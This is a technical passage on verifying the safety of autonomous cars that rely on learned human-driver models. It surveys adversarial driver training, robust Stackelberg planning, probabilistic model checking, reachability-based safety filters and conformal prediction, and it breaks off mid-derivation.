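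Other drivers trained to cause crashes respond to the car, but not necessarily as people would. Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a car to drive on a simulated highway among rule-based vehicles. They then trained an adversary, which earned 1 point if only the first car crashed, 0.5 if both crashed and −1 if only the adversary crashed. The first car's reward fell when it met this adversary. After retraining against the adversary, the car earned more reward and lasted longer, averaged over 100 runs. But the adversary earns half a point for ramming the car, and nothing in its reward favours driving like a person. Its successes therefore show that the car is vulnerable to sabotage, but not that it is unsafe with a driver whose learned reward is slightly wrong.

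Recorded traffic could supply the missing constraint. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann et al., 2025) trains simulated drivers together with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell recorded actions from simulated ones. The driver's reward for each action is log D − log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the action is real. The reward is 0 when D = 0.5 and −2.2 when D = 0.1. On two driving datasets, the resulting drivers were more robust than several alternatives and stayed closer to the recorded positions.

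Konstantinidis and colleagues built these drivers to simulate traffic, not to search for failures, but a falsifier could use the discriminator to reject any response containing an action with D below 0.1. This would exclude the rammer, as long as the recorded drivers never behaved that way, and would require no assumption about what the driver wants.

During training, the discriminator usually recognises which actions are simulated, so the average reward is negative, and simulated drivers can learn to end the simulation quickly by crashing. Konstantinidis and colleagues prevent this by adding an offset that holds the average reward at a chosen level, which encourages drivers to survive. Simulated drivers may therefore be better than real ones at recovering from a bad merge, and a planner tested against them would then look safer than it is. The discriminator can also be wrong about actions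 unlike those it was trained on. A search for collisions would tend to find such errors, much as the planner in Bakshi and Bose's experiments found plans that the learned scorer overrated.

### After a counterexample

A counterexample is a complete sequence of steering and acceleration, so an engineer can replay it and check that the bodies of the cars touch. The engineer then needs to judge whether a person might drive that way. One sign that a person would not is that only a spiked reward function would make the response optimal.

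A counterexample can matter even if the reward function that would explain the human's movements is implausible, because a driver who hasn't noticed the robot may follow the same path. The engineer should therefore also check whether the movements themselves are realistic, for instance by looking for similar ones in recorded traffic.

If the answer remains unclear, the engineer can collect data near the counterexample by putting people in a driving simulator at the same starting state, letting the robot begin its merge, and recording what they do. This is more informative than showing people clips of the predicted response and the colliding one and asking which they prefer. That comparison won't settle the question because almost everyone will reject the clip that ends in a crash, even though a driver may close the gap without intending a crash because she expects the robot to give way.

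The engineer can also restrict when the robot may attempt the manoeuvre. This involves computing the violation threshold for many combinations of gap and speed, then permitting the merge only where the threshold is well above the estimated δ. At the reported speed, running one search from each of 10,000 starting states would take about 42 minutes. The restriction has to use quantities that the robot can measure, such as the length of the gap, and its boundary needs a margin because the search does not cover the states between those tested. Local searches can also miss failures at any of the 10,000 states, so this procedure identifies dangerous conditions more reliably than safe ones.

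### Planning against the worst near-optimal response

The robot can also use the near-optimal set to choose its plan. It scores each candidate plan by the worst response in that plan's near-optimal set and picks the plan with the highest score.

Suppose in the three-action example merging gives the robot a reward of 10 if the human yields, 4 if she holds her speed and −100 if she accelerates. Waiting gives it a reward of 7 whatever she does.

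| Error bound δ | Allowed responses to a merge | Worst payoff from merging | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.075 | Yield | 10 | Merge |
| Above 0.075, up to 0.15 | Yield, hold speed | 4 | Wait |
| Above 0.15 | Yield, hold speed, accelerate | −100 | Wait |

The planner stops merging once δ exceeds 0.075, although the merge only becomes unsafe above 0.15. Between those values, merging is safe, but the planner waits because merging could have a lower payoff than waiting. An engineer who wants to consider the worst case only for safety could instead rule out any plan for which a response in the set would cause a collision, and choose among the rest by predicted payoff. That planner would keep merging until δ reached 0.15.

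A planner that averaged over a noisily rational driver's responses would instead merge once β exceeded about 12.5, when the driver still accelerates about 2% of the time. This threshold depends on the penalty of 100, and a penalty of 50 would make the robot less cautious. The worst-case planner would make the same choices with either penalty.

In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) tested this kind of worst-case planning on people. Their games imitated security patrols at Los Angeles International Airport. Three guards protected eight doors according to a random schedule, and a player chose one door to rob. Each door had its own rewards and penalties, and players earned or lost 15 cents per point. In all, 218 people played 2,960 games.

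The standard planner, DOBSS, assumes that the player picks the best door for herself and breaks ties in the guards' favour. The robust planner, COBRA, maximises the guards' worst-case payoff over all doors within 2.5 points of her best. Payoffs ranged from −10 to 10, and three or four of the eight doors usually fell within this tolerance. A third planner, MAXIMIN, maximises the guards' worst-case payoff over all eight doors. The results below are for the first of four payoff schemes, with a version of COBRA that assumes players know the guards' schedule.

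| Planner | Payoff the guards counted on | Choices that gave them at least that much |
|---|---|---|
| DOBSS | 0.39 | 7.5–20% |
| COBRA | −0.36 | 65–70% |
| MAXIMIN | −1.63 | 100% |

The ranges cover four conditions, from players who saw none of the guards' schedule to players who knew the exact probability of a guard at each door. The standard planner's prediction was nearly always too optimistic. Preparing for near-optimal choices lowered the payoff the guards counted on by 0.75 points but made it much more dependable.

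These results support using robust planning to improve average performance. Pita and colleagues found that it beat DOBSS in the first two payoff schemes when players had watched 20 rounds or knew the schedule. In the third scheme, where departures from the best door hurt the guards less, DOBSS did significantly better than the other methods when players knew the schedule. A later version of COBRA with a different setting scored −1.35 in that case, compared with −1.5 for DOBSS.

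The same figures are discouraging for a safety guarantee. Every door within the tolerance would have given the guards at least −0.36, so the 30–35% of choices that gave them less were outside it. This happened even when players knew the schedule exactly. The tolerance was already wide, and the players were engineering students with time to think and money at stake. Drivers have different aims and far more practice at driving than these players had at robbing doors, so the percentage doesn't carry over to a merge. But it is a reason not to assume that people stay within a small margin of their best response.

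Pita and colleagues also modelled what players believed about the guards. People who have seen little of a random schedule tend to assume that every option is equally likely, and versions of COBRA that allowed for this often did even better. In the first scheme, with the schedule known, one version averaged −0.33, against −2.19 for DOBSS. The merging car's planner has a similar weakness because it assumes the driver foresees the robot's whole plan. If she misreads the plan, her response may be reasonable given what she expects but still fall far outside the near-optimal set.

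How much the robot loses by planning this way depends on how strongly it can influence the human. Gan and colleagues measure this influence by the inducibility gap, Δ. For every response the human might make, the robot has some strategy that makes that response better for the human than any other by at least Δ, and Δ is the largest number for which this is true. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the robot loses at most 2δ/Δ by planning robustly, provided 2δ is smaller than Δ. If Δ is 0.5 and 2δ is 0.1, the loss is at most 0.2.

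The proof constructs a strategy in which the leader mostly plays what would be best against an exact optimiser, but with probability 2δ/Δ switches to a strategy that makes the desired response better by Δ. On average, the desired response is then better than every alternative by at least 2δ, so a follower within the tolerance has to choose it.

A merging robot can't copy this directly, because the argument requires the follower to respond to the leader's probabilities, whereas a driver responds to the merge she sees. But the robot can choose a plan that makes yielding more clearly her best option. Suppose it could signal first and move over slowly, so that her learned rewards become 1.00 for yielding, 0.70 for holding speed and 0.40 for accelerating. If this plan gives the robot a payoff of 8 when she yields, it is the best choice for δ between 0.075 and 0.15, since only yielding is then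 in the set and waiting gives 7. A planner that treats R_H as exact would merge at once, and one that prepares for every physically possible response would wait. Gan and colleagues construct a game with the same feature, in which both extremes fall short of the robust strategy by at least a quarter of the payoff range.

The exact algorithm of Gan and colleagues finds the robust plan by going through every subset of the follower's responses. Three responses have 8 subsets and twenty have about a million, so the method suits a planner that distinguishes a few manoeuvres, such as yielding and accelerating. With continuous steering, the robot would have to run a search like Ipopt's for each candidate plan. At 0.25 seconds per search, 100 candidates would take 25 seconds, which is too slow for a decision in traffic, though an engineer could run the searches in advance for common situations.

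Several human drivers add another complication because they also respond to one another. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) studies a leader facing multiple followers who may settle into any of several equilibria, meaning combinations of choices that no follower would change alone. A single follower who is indifferent between two options might choose the one that is better for the leader. But with multiple followers, the equilibrium that is best for the leader may be worse for all of them than another, so the paper has the leader prepare for the worst equilibrium. It also notes that the set of equilibria can be very sensitive to the leader's choice, so a small departure from the intended plan may change how the followers respond.

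Local search causes a further problem when it is part of the planner. If the solver misses the dangerous response to a candidate plan, that plan gets too high a score, and the planner is more likely to choose it. The chosen plan is therefore more likely than a typical candidate to have a failure that the solver missed. An engineer should search that plan for failures again, with more restarts or with a method that gives global bounds. A variant of adaptive stress testing from Lee looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, so it could reveal collisions that the robust planner causes and the original planner avoids.

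## Proving safety while the robot and the human keep responding

The search for a dangerous driver keeps the robot's plan fixed for the whole horizon, but in traffic the robot replans after every action and the driver reacts to each one. Sadigh describes analyzing errors in the learned reward as a step towards the safety of the whole human-robot system. The next step is to verify the closed loop, in which the robot and the human keep observing each other and choosing new actions.

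### What a check of one plan misses

A fixed-plan check can report a collision that the robot would avoid. Suppose the horizon is five steps, and the search finds that the cars collide at step five if the driver holds her speed throughout. After one step, the robot can see that she hasn't braked. If it still has room to return to its own lane, it can replan and avoid the collision. The counterexample proves only that the original plan is unsafe. To test the robot itself, an engineer has to rerun the encounter with replanning switched on and let the driver respond to each new plan.

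The check can also miss collisions. Suppose δ = 0.1, so the near-optimal response set allows any shortfall below 0.2. Braking one step later than predicted lowers the driver's reward by 0.06 and is harmless. Braking two steps late lowers it by 0.25 and causes a crash. The merge passes the check because the set excludes the two-step delay. But once the driver has held her speed for one step, the 0.06 is already lost, and a further delay lowers her reward by only about 0.19 more. That is within the limit when the robot replans, so she may delay again and cause a collision. The error bound applies afresh from each new state, allowing a new shortfall of up to 2δ each time. Checking the new plan would reveal the danger, but the robot may no longer have a safe plan to switch to.

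The robot therefore needs a safe way out of every state it can reach, including those it reaches by following plans that passed the check. Whether it has one depends on its policy, which assigns an action to every state. Engineers can build a finite model of both cars and compute the probability of a collision, or they can compute the set of states from which the robot isn't guaranteed to avoid one.

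### Learned drivers as finite models

A Markov chain is a finite set of states with a probability of moving from each state to each of the others. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds actions, so the probabilities depend on the action as well as the state. To model a merge, an engineer can divide the gap and the speeds into ranges and treat each combination as a state. The learned model of the driver supplies the probabilities. The robot chooses an action in every state, so the MDP includes replanning.

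A probabilistic model checker computes the chance that such a system reaches a failure state. It assigns a chance of 1 to every failure state and works backwards. The chance from any other state is the average of the chances from the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is. If the robot's policy hasn't been fixed, the checker chooses the action with the lowest chance of failure in each state.

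Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior* (2014), built a Markov chain from driving data, without a reward function. Subjects drove four courses in a simulator while a phone prompted them to answer calls and texts and a camera recorded their posture. A program sorted the data into 150 clusters according to the road ahead and the driver's posture. For each cluster, it used the recorded steering to predict where a car travelling at about 60 mph would be 1.2 seconds later. The shares of these trajectories that ended in the left lane, in the right lane or off the road became the transition probabilities. An hour of driving contains only 3,000 separate 1.2-second stretches, or about 20 per cluster, so probabilities estimated from an hour of data are rough.

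To allow for this, Sadigh and colleagues replaced each set of probabilities with a range and computed the highest and lowest chance of leaving the road. In the simpler version, a "confidence level" CL turns a measured probability p into the interval from CL·p to (2 − CL)·p. At 95%, a measured 0.20 becomes 0.19 to 0.21, regardless of how many trajectories were used to estimate it. The other version keeps all probabilities that make the observed data likely enough. In both versions, the set shrinks as the confidence level rises, whereas a statistical confidence set should grow. As printed, the formula for the likelihood version gives a "95%" set that would contain the true probabilities only about 5% of the time, under the approximation the formula itself uses. The level is better understood as a measure of how much the engineer trusts the data.

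The comparisons are still useful. For all three drivers with reported results, the chance of leaving the road was higher when the driver was distracted and when there was an obstacle in the lane. Treating the measured probabilities as exact gave a noticeably lower chance than allowing for uncertainty. However, no robot takes part, and the driver stays attentive or distracted for the entire manoeuvre, so the study shows how to check a model of a driver but not an interaction between a driver and a robot.

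Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks*, added a robot to a simulation of a person who crosses a grid while trying to follow a path, avoid obstacles and pick up litter. For each aim, a learned table gives the value of stepping left, straight on or right, depending on the distance and angle to the nearest relevant object. Inverse reinforcement learning can supply the weights of the three aims. A program adds up the weighted values and uses the noisily rational formula, with temperature 1/β, to convert the totals into a probability for each step.

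The tables sometimes leave her behaviour open. In one example, two obstacles are equally near, one 26° off her heading and the other 63° off, and the model doesn't specify which one she avoids. At a temperature of 0.075, the published values imply a 15% chance of stepping left if she avoids the obstacle at 26°, and 0.5% if she avoids the one at 63°. Junges and colleagues have the model checker check both cases and report the highest and lowest probabilities.

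Adding the robot turns the model into a stochastic game. The robot chooses its own moves, an opponent settles the open questions about the human in the way least favourable to the robot, and the remaining outcomes are random. The model for an 8 × 8 grid with seven objects had 16 million states and took 20 hours to build and three hours to check. Building the model for an 11 × 11 grid took 198 hours. Construction was slow partly because nearly all the learned probabilities differ, which prevents the program from merging similar states. Junges and colleagues cut the construction time for the larger grid to 19 seconds by assuming that the open questions about the human are settled in the robot's favour. That assumption can help in finding a plan, but it can't support a safety claim.

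Model checking also exposed faults in the human model. The simulated person usually wandered in wavy lines, because the tables didn't penalise detours, and often walked off the grid, because the tables contained no information about its edge. A proof based on this model would have applied only to someone who walks that way. There were also no data on how people avoid a moving robot, the kind of reaction a merging car depends on, so in one version the person treated the robot as a stationary obstacle and in another she ignored it.

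### From a reward error to a range of probabilities

Junges and colleagues wanted to know how sensitive their results were to the learned values, but the available tools couldn't handle the exponentials in the formula. A bound on the reward error gives a simple answer. Let p be the learned probability that a noisily rational human with β = 1 chooses action a. The odds of a against all the other actions together are

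p / (1 − p) = exp(R_H(a)) / Σ_b exp(R_H(b)),

where the sum covers every action except a. If each reward can be wrong by at most δ, the numerator can be too low by a factor of at most e^δ, and the denominator too high by at most the same factor. The true odds are therefore at most e^(2δ) times the learned odds, the same limit as for two individual actions. Converting the odds back gives an upper limit on the true probability p†:

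p† ≤ p·e^(2δ) / (1 − p + p·e^(2δ)).

Replacing 2δ with −2δ gives the lower limit.

Suppose the model gives a driver a 0.10 chance of not braking, which is odds of 1 to 9. At δ = 0.1, the odds can rise by a factor of 1.22, which raises the probability to 0.1195. If a collision requires her to fail to brake twice, and the two choices are independent, the probability of a collision rises from 0.0100 to at most 0.0143. If it required five failures in a row, the probability could rise by a factor of 2.4.

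The result depends strongly on β, because the general factor is e^(2βδ):

| β | Highest chance of not braking once | Highest chance of not braking twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.054 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

Each row starts from a learned chance of 0.10 and uses δ = 0.1. When β is high, an error that changes which option has the highest reward changes the driver's behaviour almost completely. As β grows without limit, the calculation comes to resemble Theorem 1.

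In this example, the assumption that the driver's choices are independent affects the result even more than δ does. If she fails to brake because she is looking at her phone, she will probably fail again a moment later. If the first failure guaranteed the second, the chance of both would be 0.1195, about eight times the figure for independent choices. The model can account for this by including her attention in the state, as the 2014 driver model does.

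The reward in the formula must also include the later consequences of the choice, so δ has to cover the errors at every step that the choice affects.

### The worst case over all allowed probabilities

A robust MDP is an MDP whose probabilities may lie anywhere in a given set. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) explains it as a game against an opponent called nature, who picks the probabilities that are worst for the robot. When each probability has an interval, a program can easily find the worst case at a single state. It gives every outcome its lowest allowed probability, then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous outcome.

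Suppose that after a merge the driver brakes with probability 0.80, holds her speed with probability 0.15 and accelerates with probability 0.05. If the chances of a later collision are 0, 5% and 50% respectively, the overall chance is 3.25%. At δ = 0.1 and β = 1, the probability of accelerating can rise to 0.060 and that of braking can fall to 0.766, which leaves 0.174 for holding speed and raises the chance of a collision to 3.89%. The exact maximum is 3.80%, because no single set of reward errors produces all of these probabilities. The interval method overstates the risk slightly but never understates it. Repeating the calculation backwards through the states gives an upper limit on the collision probability for the entire encounter.

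This calculation lets nature choose separately in every state. Suilen and colleagues call a set of probabilities rectangular if it permits this. Errors in different states are often connected, however. A driver who cares less about clearance than the model assumes will probably do so at both 10 metres and 12 metres, but nature can make her careless at 10 metres and timid at 12. The resulting limit is valid but may be too high. Including the connections in the model would rule out such drivers, but it generally makes the problem harder to solve. Another modelling choice is whether nature must pick the same probabilities each time the system returns to a state. That restriction is justified if the driver's true reward is fixed, but not if her mood changes during the encounter.

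*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends the method to two players, such as the human and the robot, who act at the same moment without seeing each other's choice. If the players have opposite aims, nature can join the robot's opponent, and the problem becomes an ordinary game. On standard test problems, these checks took at most twice as long as checks with exact probabilities, and the largest models had over 2 million states. The method requires every possible transition to have a probability above zero throughout its interval. The noisily rational formula meets this condition because it never gives an action a probability of zero.

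Giving the driver opposite aims means assuming that she wants a crash. He and Parker also handle players with separate aims, but this takes much more computation. For a robot-coordination game with 20,450 states, the time rose from 9 seconds with exact probabilities to 48 minutes with intervals. A solution also may not exist, because strategies that suit both players under one set of probabilities may not suit them under another. When several solutions exist, the program picks the one with the highest guaranteed total for the two players, but real drivers have no particular reason to follow it. For a merge with a learned human model, it makes more sense to treat the driver's choices as random, with probabilities that lie within the intervals, and let only the robot optimise.

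Intervals can also be estimated from observed behaviour, without a δ. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) counts how often each transition occurs and derives a limit on worst-case performance that holds with high confidence after any number of observations. It needs less data because it splits the state into components. For example, if braking depends only on the gap and the relative speed, observations from different lane positions can be pooled. With ten ranges each for gap and speed and twenty for lane position, there are 100 situations to learn instead of 2,000. The limit depends on this split being correct. If braking also depends on lane position, the pooled estimate will be wrong for some positions however many observations there are.

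These probabilities describe the finite model, but the real cars move continuously. Two cars have eight state variables if each has two coordinates, a heading and a speed. Dividing each variable into twenty ranges would give 25.6 billion states. Describing one car relative to the other reduces the variables to five and the states to 3.2 million, which is feasible but coarse. If one range covers gaps from 10 to 12 metres, the engineer still has to show that the probabilities assigned to it hold for every gap in that range.

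### Guarding against every human action

Reachability analysis can do without probabilities. It treats the encounter as a zero-sum game, in which the human tries to cause a collision and the robot tries to prevent one. Let ℓ(x) be the safety margin in state x, for example the distance between the cars minus the smallest acceptable distance. The value V_k(x) is the smallest margin that will occur over the next k steps if the robot does its best and the human does her worst. It starts from V_0 = ℓ and satisfies

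V_{k+1}(x) = min { ℓ(x), max over u_R of min over u_H of V_k(x′) },

where u_R and u_H are single actions and x′ is the state they lead to. The human's minimum is on the inside, so she gets to know the robot's current action before she chooses her own.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability solves the continuous-time version of this equation. The states with V ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube, from which the robot can't guarantee that it will avoid a collision within the time considered. A safety filter, a runtime check that can replace the planner's action, leaves the planner in control until the state reaches the edge of the tube. The filter then applies the robot's best action for avoiding a collision.

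Letting the robot respond corrects both faults of the fixed-plan check. The robot can choose a new action in every state, so the tube leaves out states where a collision is possible but the robot could avoid it. From any state outside the tube, the robot always has an escape, whatever the human does. However, a tube computed over two seconds guarantees safety for only two seconds, and a car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs four seconds to stop. The guarantee holds indefinitely only if extending the time horizon no longer enlarges the tube.

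The usual tube is very large because it includes every action the human's car can perform. Suppose the robot has just merged in front of a driver travelling at the same speed, and traffic prevents the robot from accelerating or leaving the lane. If the driver can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², she can close a gap of 6 metres in two seconds, so every gap up to 6 metres is inside the tube. If she never accelerates at more than 0.5 m/s², a gap of just over 1 metre is enough. A filter that uses the full tube will stop many merges that attentive drivers would easily accommodate.

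### Adjusting the human's limits to the evidence

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, keep the zero-sum game but let the human use only the actions that a learned model considers plausible. The filter repeats the following steps as the encounter unfolds:

1. Predict the human's behaviour in two roles. As a follower, she responds to the robot's plan. As a leader, she chooses her actions on the assumption that the robot will respond to her.
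2. Compare both predictions with what she has just done, and update the probability of each role together with each of three values of β: 0.1, 1 and 20.
3. Average the predictions over these six combinations, and drop every action sequence with a probability of 0.001 or less.
4. Find the lowest and highest acceleration and turning rate that occur anywhere in the remaining sequences.
5. Use the tube for a human who may do anything within those limits.

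If the human behaves like a follower who makes room for the robot, the limits tighten and the tube shrinks. If neither role explains her behaviour, the probability shifts to β = 0.1, which models her choices as almost random. More sequences then pass the cut-off, the limits widen, and the tube grows towards its full size. As in the method of Bobu and colleagues, a low β indicates that the model fits badly.

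For a single role and value of β, the cut-off in step 3 is equivalent to an error bound. If the most probable sequence has probability p_max, the program keeps every sequence whose learned reward is within (1/β)·ln(p_max/0.001) of the best. With β = 20 and p_max = 0.5, the allowed shortfall is 0.31, as in a near-optimal set with δ = 0.155. With β = 0.1 and p_max = 0.02, it is about 30. The filter in effect adjusts δ as it processes observations of the driver, so an engineer doesn't have to choose one value in advance.

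However, the effect of the 0.001 cut-off depends on the number of trajectories sampled, because the program compares a finite sample and each trajectory's probability depends on how many there are. If a sample contained 2,000 trajectories and the driver behaved entirely at random, each would have a probability of 0.0005. The filter would then wrongly drop every trajectory.

Tian and colleagues simulated a roundabout and a highway lane change with three kinds of driver. One followed the model, one followed it imprecisely, and one ignored the robot and kept the controls constant, as a distracted person might. Each test had 20 encounters. The override rate measures how often the filter took control from the planner.

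| Scenario and driver | Override rate, full tube | Override rate, inferred tube | Gain in robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28% |
| Roundabout, imprecise | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18% |
| Roundabout, ignores the robot | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.1% |
| Highway, follows the model | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24% |
| Highway, imprecise | 43.2 | 17.4 | 15% |
| Highway, ignores the robot | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.1% |

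There were no collisions with either tube. The filter interfered much less with cooperative drivers and was almost as cautious as the full tube with the driver who ignored the robot. But 20 encounters without a collision are statistically consistent with a true collision rate of up to 14%, so the safety argument has to rely mainly on the mathematics.

Two further tests each removed part of the method. When the filter inferred the human's role but not β, 25% of roundabout encounters with the distracted driver ended in a collision. A filter that treats its human model as fully reliable can be dangerous even if it solves the zero-sum game correctly, because the game covers the wrong set of human actions. When the filter inferred β but used a model in which people ignore the robot, there were no collisions, but it overrode the planner about as often as the full tube did (24.7 against 23.3). The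 model assumed that people wouldn't react, so it fitted badly whenever they did, and the filter reverted to cautious behavior.

Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between pairs of human drivers, with one car in the role of the robot. They compared the full and inferred tubes with one computed in hindsight from the accelerations and turning rates the other driver went on to use. The inferred tube was much closer in size to the hindsight tube than the full tube was, and fewer encounters were classed as unsafe with it. Human drivers still entered it in some encounters, and even the hindsight tube was more cautious than they were, partly because its computation treats the other driver as an opponent within the limits of those controls, when she was presumably trying to avoid a crash too. The replay is good evidence that the inferred tube is less overcautious on real roads,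 but it provides little evidence about collisions, because the recorded drivers couldn't react to anything the filter would have done differently.

### What the inferred tube guarantees

The robot is guaranteed to avoid a collision for the next two seconds if it starts outside the tube, the filter takes over at the edge, the physical model and the sensors are accurate, and the human stays within the inferred limits. The proof does not establish the last condition. The limits come from a learned reward, three values of β, a sample of trajectories and a cut-off, any of which may be wrong for a particular driver.

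The danger is greatest after the model stops fitting the human's behaviour and before the filter detects the change. Suppose the driver in the earlier example seemed cooperative, so the filter reduced the tube from 6 metres to 1 metre and the robot settled 1.5 metres in front of her. She then looks at her phone and presses the accelerator. Her car gains speed at 3 m/s² and closes the gap in one second. The filter uses the last two seconds of driving, so at the moment of impact half of its evidence still dates from when she was cooperating.

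Noticing the change sooner may not help, because the robot is already inside the tube when it grows back to 6 metres. The filter will still apply the best avoiding action, but no action is guaranteed to work from inside the full tube. To be protected against every sudden change, the robot would have to stay outside the full tube at all times, which would remove the benefit of learning about the driver. Belief-space safety filters address this problem more directly by including the robot's changing beliefs about the human in the state. The simulations don't measure the risk of a sudden change well, because the distracted driver kept her controls constant instead of cooperating first and then changing.

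### Too many dimensions for a grid

Standard programs for Hamilton–Jacobi reachability compute the value at every point of a grid. Tian and colleagues describe the two cars with five variables. At 50 points per variable, the grid has about 312 million points and takes up 1.25 gigabytes at four bytes per value. A grid over all eight variables of the two cars would need 156 terabytes. Each additional road user multiplies the size.

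The filter also needs a different tube for each set of human limits, and computing one while driving would take too long. Tian and colleagues therefore compute a bank of tubes in advance and look up the right one. The limits consist of four numbers, the lowest and highest acceleration and turning rate, so five settings for each would require 625 tubes. Rounding the limits outwards preserves the guarantee, since a tube computed for a wider range of human actions also covers any narrower range within it.

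Neural networks can estimate the value without a grid. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict whether a humanoid robot would fall or be hit by a thrown ball. Older methods update the estimate for each state from the estimate for the next one, so information about a fall 100 steps away spreads back only one step at a time. Chen and colleagues instead look ahead a random number of steps, 100 on average in their main setting, and combine the worst moment along the way with the estimate at the end. They prove that the ideal version of this calculation converges to a single answer, and that this answer approaches the true value as the average look-ahead grows.

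The proof doesn't cover the trained network, which can still be wrong about individual states. The most dangerous error is to classify a state as safe when the robot is about to fail:

| Task | Dangerous states missed, new method | Dangerous states missed, one-step method |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 0.2% | 49% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 6.5% | 60% |
| Simulation, thrown balls | 6.1% | 60% |
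| Real robot, flat ground | 20% | 45% |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 31% | 72% |

The improvement is large, but a filter that misses a fifth of the dangerous states on a real robot can't provide a guarantee. Better training on the same simulated data probably wouldn't fix this, because a network that learned directly from the outcomes of complete simulated runs still missed 20% of dangerous states on flat ground and 23% with thrown balls when it ran on the real robot. Chen and colleagues also evaluate the robot's existing policy under disturbances sampled during training, whereas a tube for a merging car has to cover the worst actions that a human might choose within her limits. Those actions may be rare or absent in the training data.

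## Statistical guarantees when people react to the robot

A tube built from inferred limits protects the robot only while the human stays within those limits, which is assumed rather than proven. An engineer can instead measure how wrong the predictions were in past encounters and keep the robot far enough away to allow for errors of that size. Conformal prediction uses held-out data to set this margin so that errors on new data will stay within it with a chosen probability. It uses errors in predicted positions or in a safety condition, so it doesn't need a bound on the reward error.

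### A margin from past errors

Suppose an engineer records nine merges that were not used to fit the model. For each merge, she finds the greatest distance between the other car's predicted and actual positions. These errors are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 and 2.3 metres.

She wants a margin that the next error has at most a 20% chance of exceeding (α = 0.2). She sorts the n recorded errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With nine errors, that position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth error gives a margin of 1.4 metres. The new merge will add a tenth error. If that error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order, it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, and so of being no more than 1.4 metres. For α = 0.05, she would need the tenth error but has only nine, and the smallest number of merges that would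 work is 19.

The ten places are equally likely if the data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the calibration and new data would not change their joint distribution. Merges meet this condition if they are independent, the drivers come from the same population, and the robot uses the same plan each time.

The robot can now add 1.4 metres to the distance it must keep from the other car's predicted position. The learned reward may still supply that prediction, but a poor reward will make the margin wide. The guarantee doesn't require the driver to maximise any reward. Drivers looking at their phones don't invalidate it, provided they are as common in the calibration data as on the road. The engineer also doesn't have to estimate δ from preference questions.

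In exchange, she accepts that one merge in five can produce an error larger than this margin, whereas Theorem 1 covers every driver within the error bound. Not every larger error causes a collision, since the other car may have moved away from the robot.

The 80% is also an average over possible calibration sets. If the nine recorded drivers were unusually predictable, the margin would be too small, and every later merge would use it. Under a stronger guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ_j over the draw of the calibration data, the chance that a new error exceeds the margin is at most α. Here j is the calibration round, and δ_j is unrelated to the reward error bound δ.

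### Why a new margin makes old data unreliable

The engineer recorded the nine merges under one robot plan. Once the robot has to keep an extra 1.4 metres, its planner may choose a longer gap or start moving over earlier. Other drivers then respond to a different manoeuvre, and their errors may be larger or smaller than before. The new merge is therefore no longer exchangeable with the old ones, an effect called policy-induced distribution shift. If the engineer records more merges under the new plan, she gets a new margin, which changes the plan again.

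*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the problem with a simulated car and pedestrian. The pedestrian walks at 0.5 m/s and also moves directly away from the car at 1/(s² + 1) m/s, where s is the distance between them in metres. This additional speed is less than 0.04 m/s at 5 metres but 0.5 m/s at 1 metre. The model that predicts the pedestrian's path leaves out this reaction.

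The car starts with a large margin and keeps well away, so the prediction is nearly right. A method that simply recalibrates after each batch of encounters therefore sets a much smaller margin. The car then passes closer, and the pedestrian moves aside further than the new margin allows. The target was for at least 90% of pedestrians to stay within the margin, but the share fell to almost zero in the early rounds and recovered only after the margin had settled. Calibrating on pedestrians who didn't react to the car also gave a share near zero, with a margin of about 0.54 metres.

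These figures exaggerate the danger to pedestrians, because someone who moves directly away from the car tends to become safer. A real person might instead step into the road because the car has slowed down.

### Recalibrating with an allowance for the next plan

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add an allowance for how much people could change their behaviour when the plan changes. Their method works in rounds called episodes:

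1. Run the current plan many times and record the prediction error in each run, or rollout.
2. Use these errors to calculate a margin q_j that is valid for the current plan.
3. Find a new margin r_{j+1} and a matching plan such that the new margin covers both q_j and the largest possible effect of the change in plan.
4. Run the new plan and repeat.

A lemma limits that effect. Take one person with fixed intentions, and let y_t(π) be her position at step t when the robot follows plan π. Then there is a constant K_H such that

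max_t ‖y_t(π′) − y_t(π)‖ ≤ K_H · ‖π′ − π‖,

where ‖π′ − π‖ is the largest difference between the two plans' controls at any step. The lemma assumes that the motions of the robot and the person are Lipschitz continuous. This means that changing the current positions or controls by some amount changes the next positions by at most a fixed multiple of that amount. Since the prediction error is a distance, it can't grow by more than the person's movement does. The new margin therefore has to satisfy

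r_{j+1} ≥ q_j + K_H · ‖π_{j+1} − π_j‖.

If the planner finds a plan that stays a safe distance from every path within this margin, then with confidence 1 − δ_j the new plan is safe with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee holds before anyone runs the new plan.

Each side of the inequality depends on the other, because the planner needs the margin before it can choose the plan. One solution is to try different margins and run the planner for each. A quicker one assumes that the plan changes by at most K_R for each unit of change in the margin. Writing κ for K_H · K_R, the smallest sufficient margin when q_j is below the current margin r_j is

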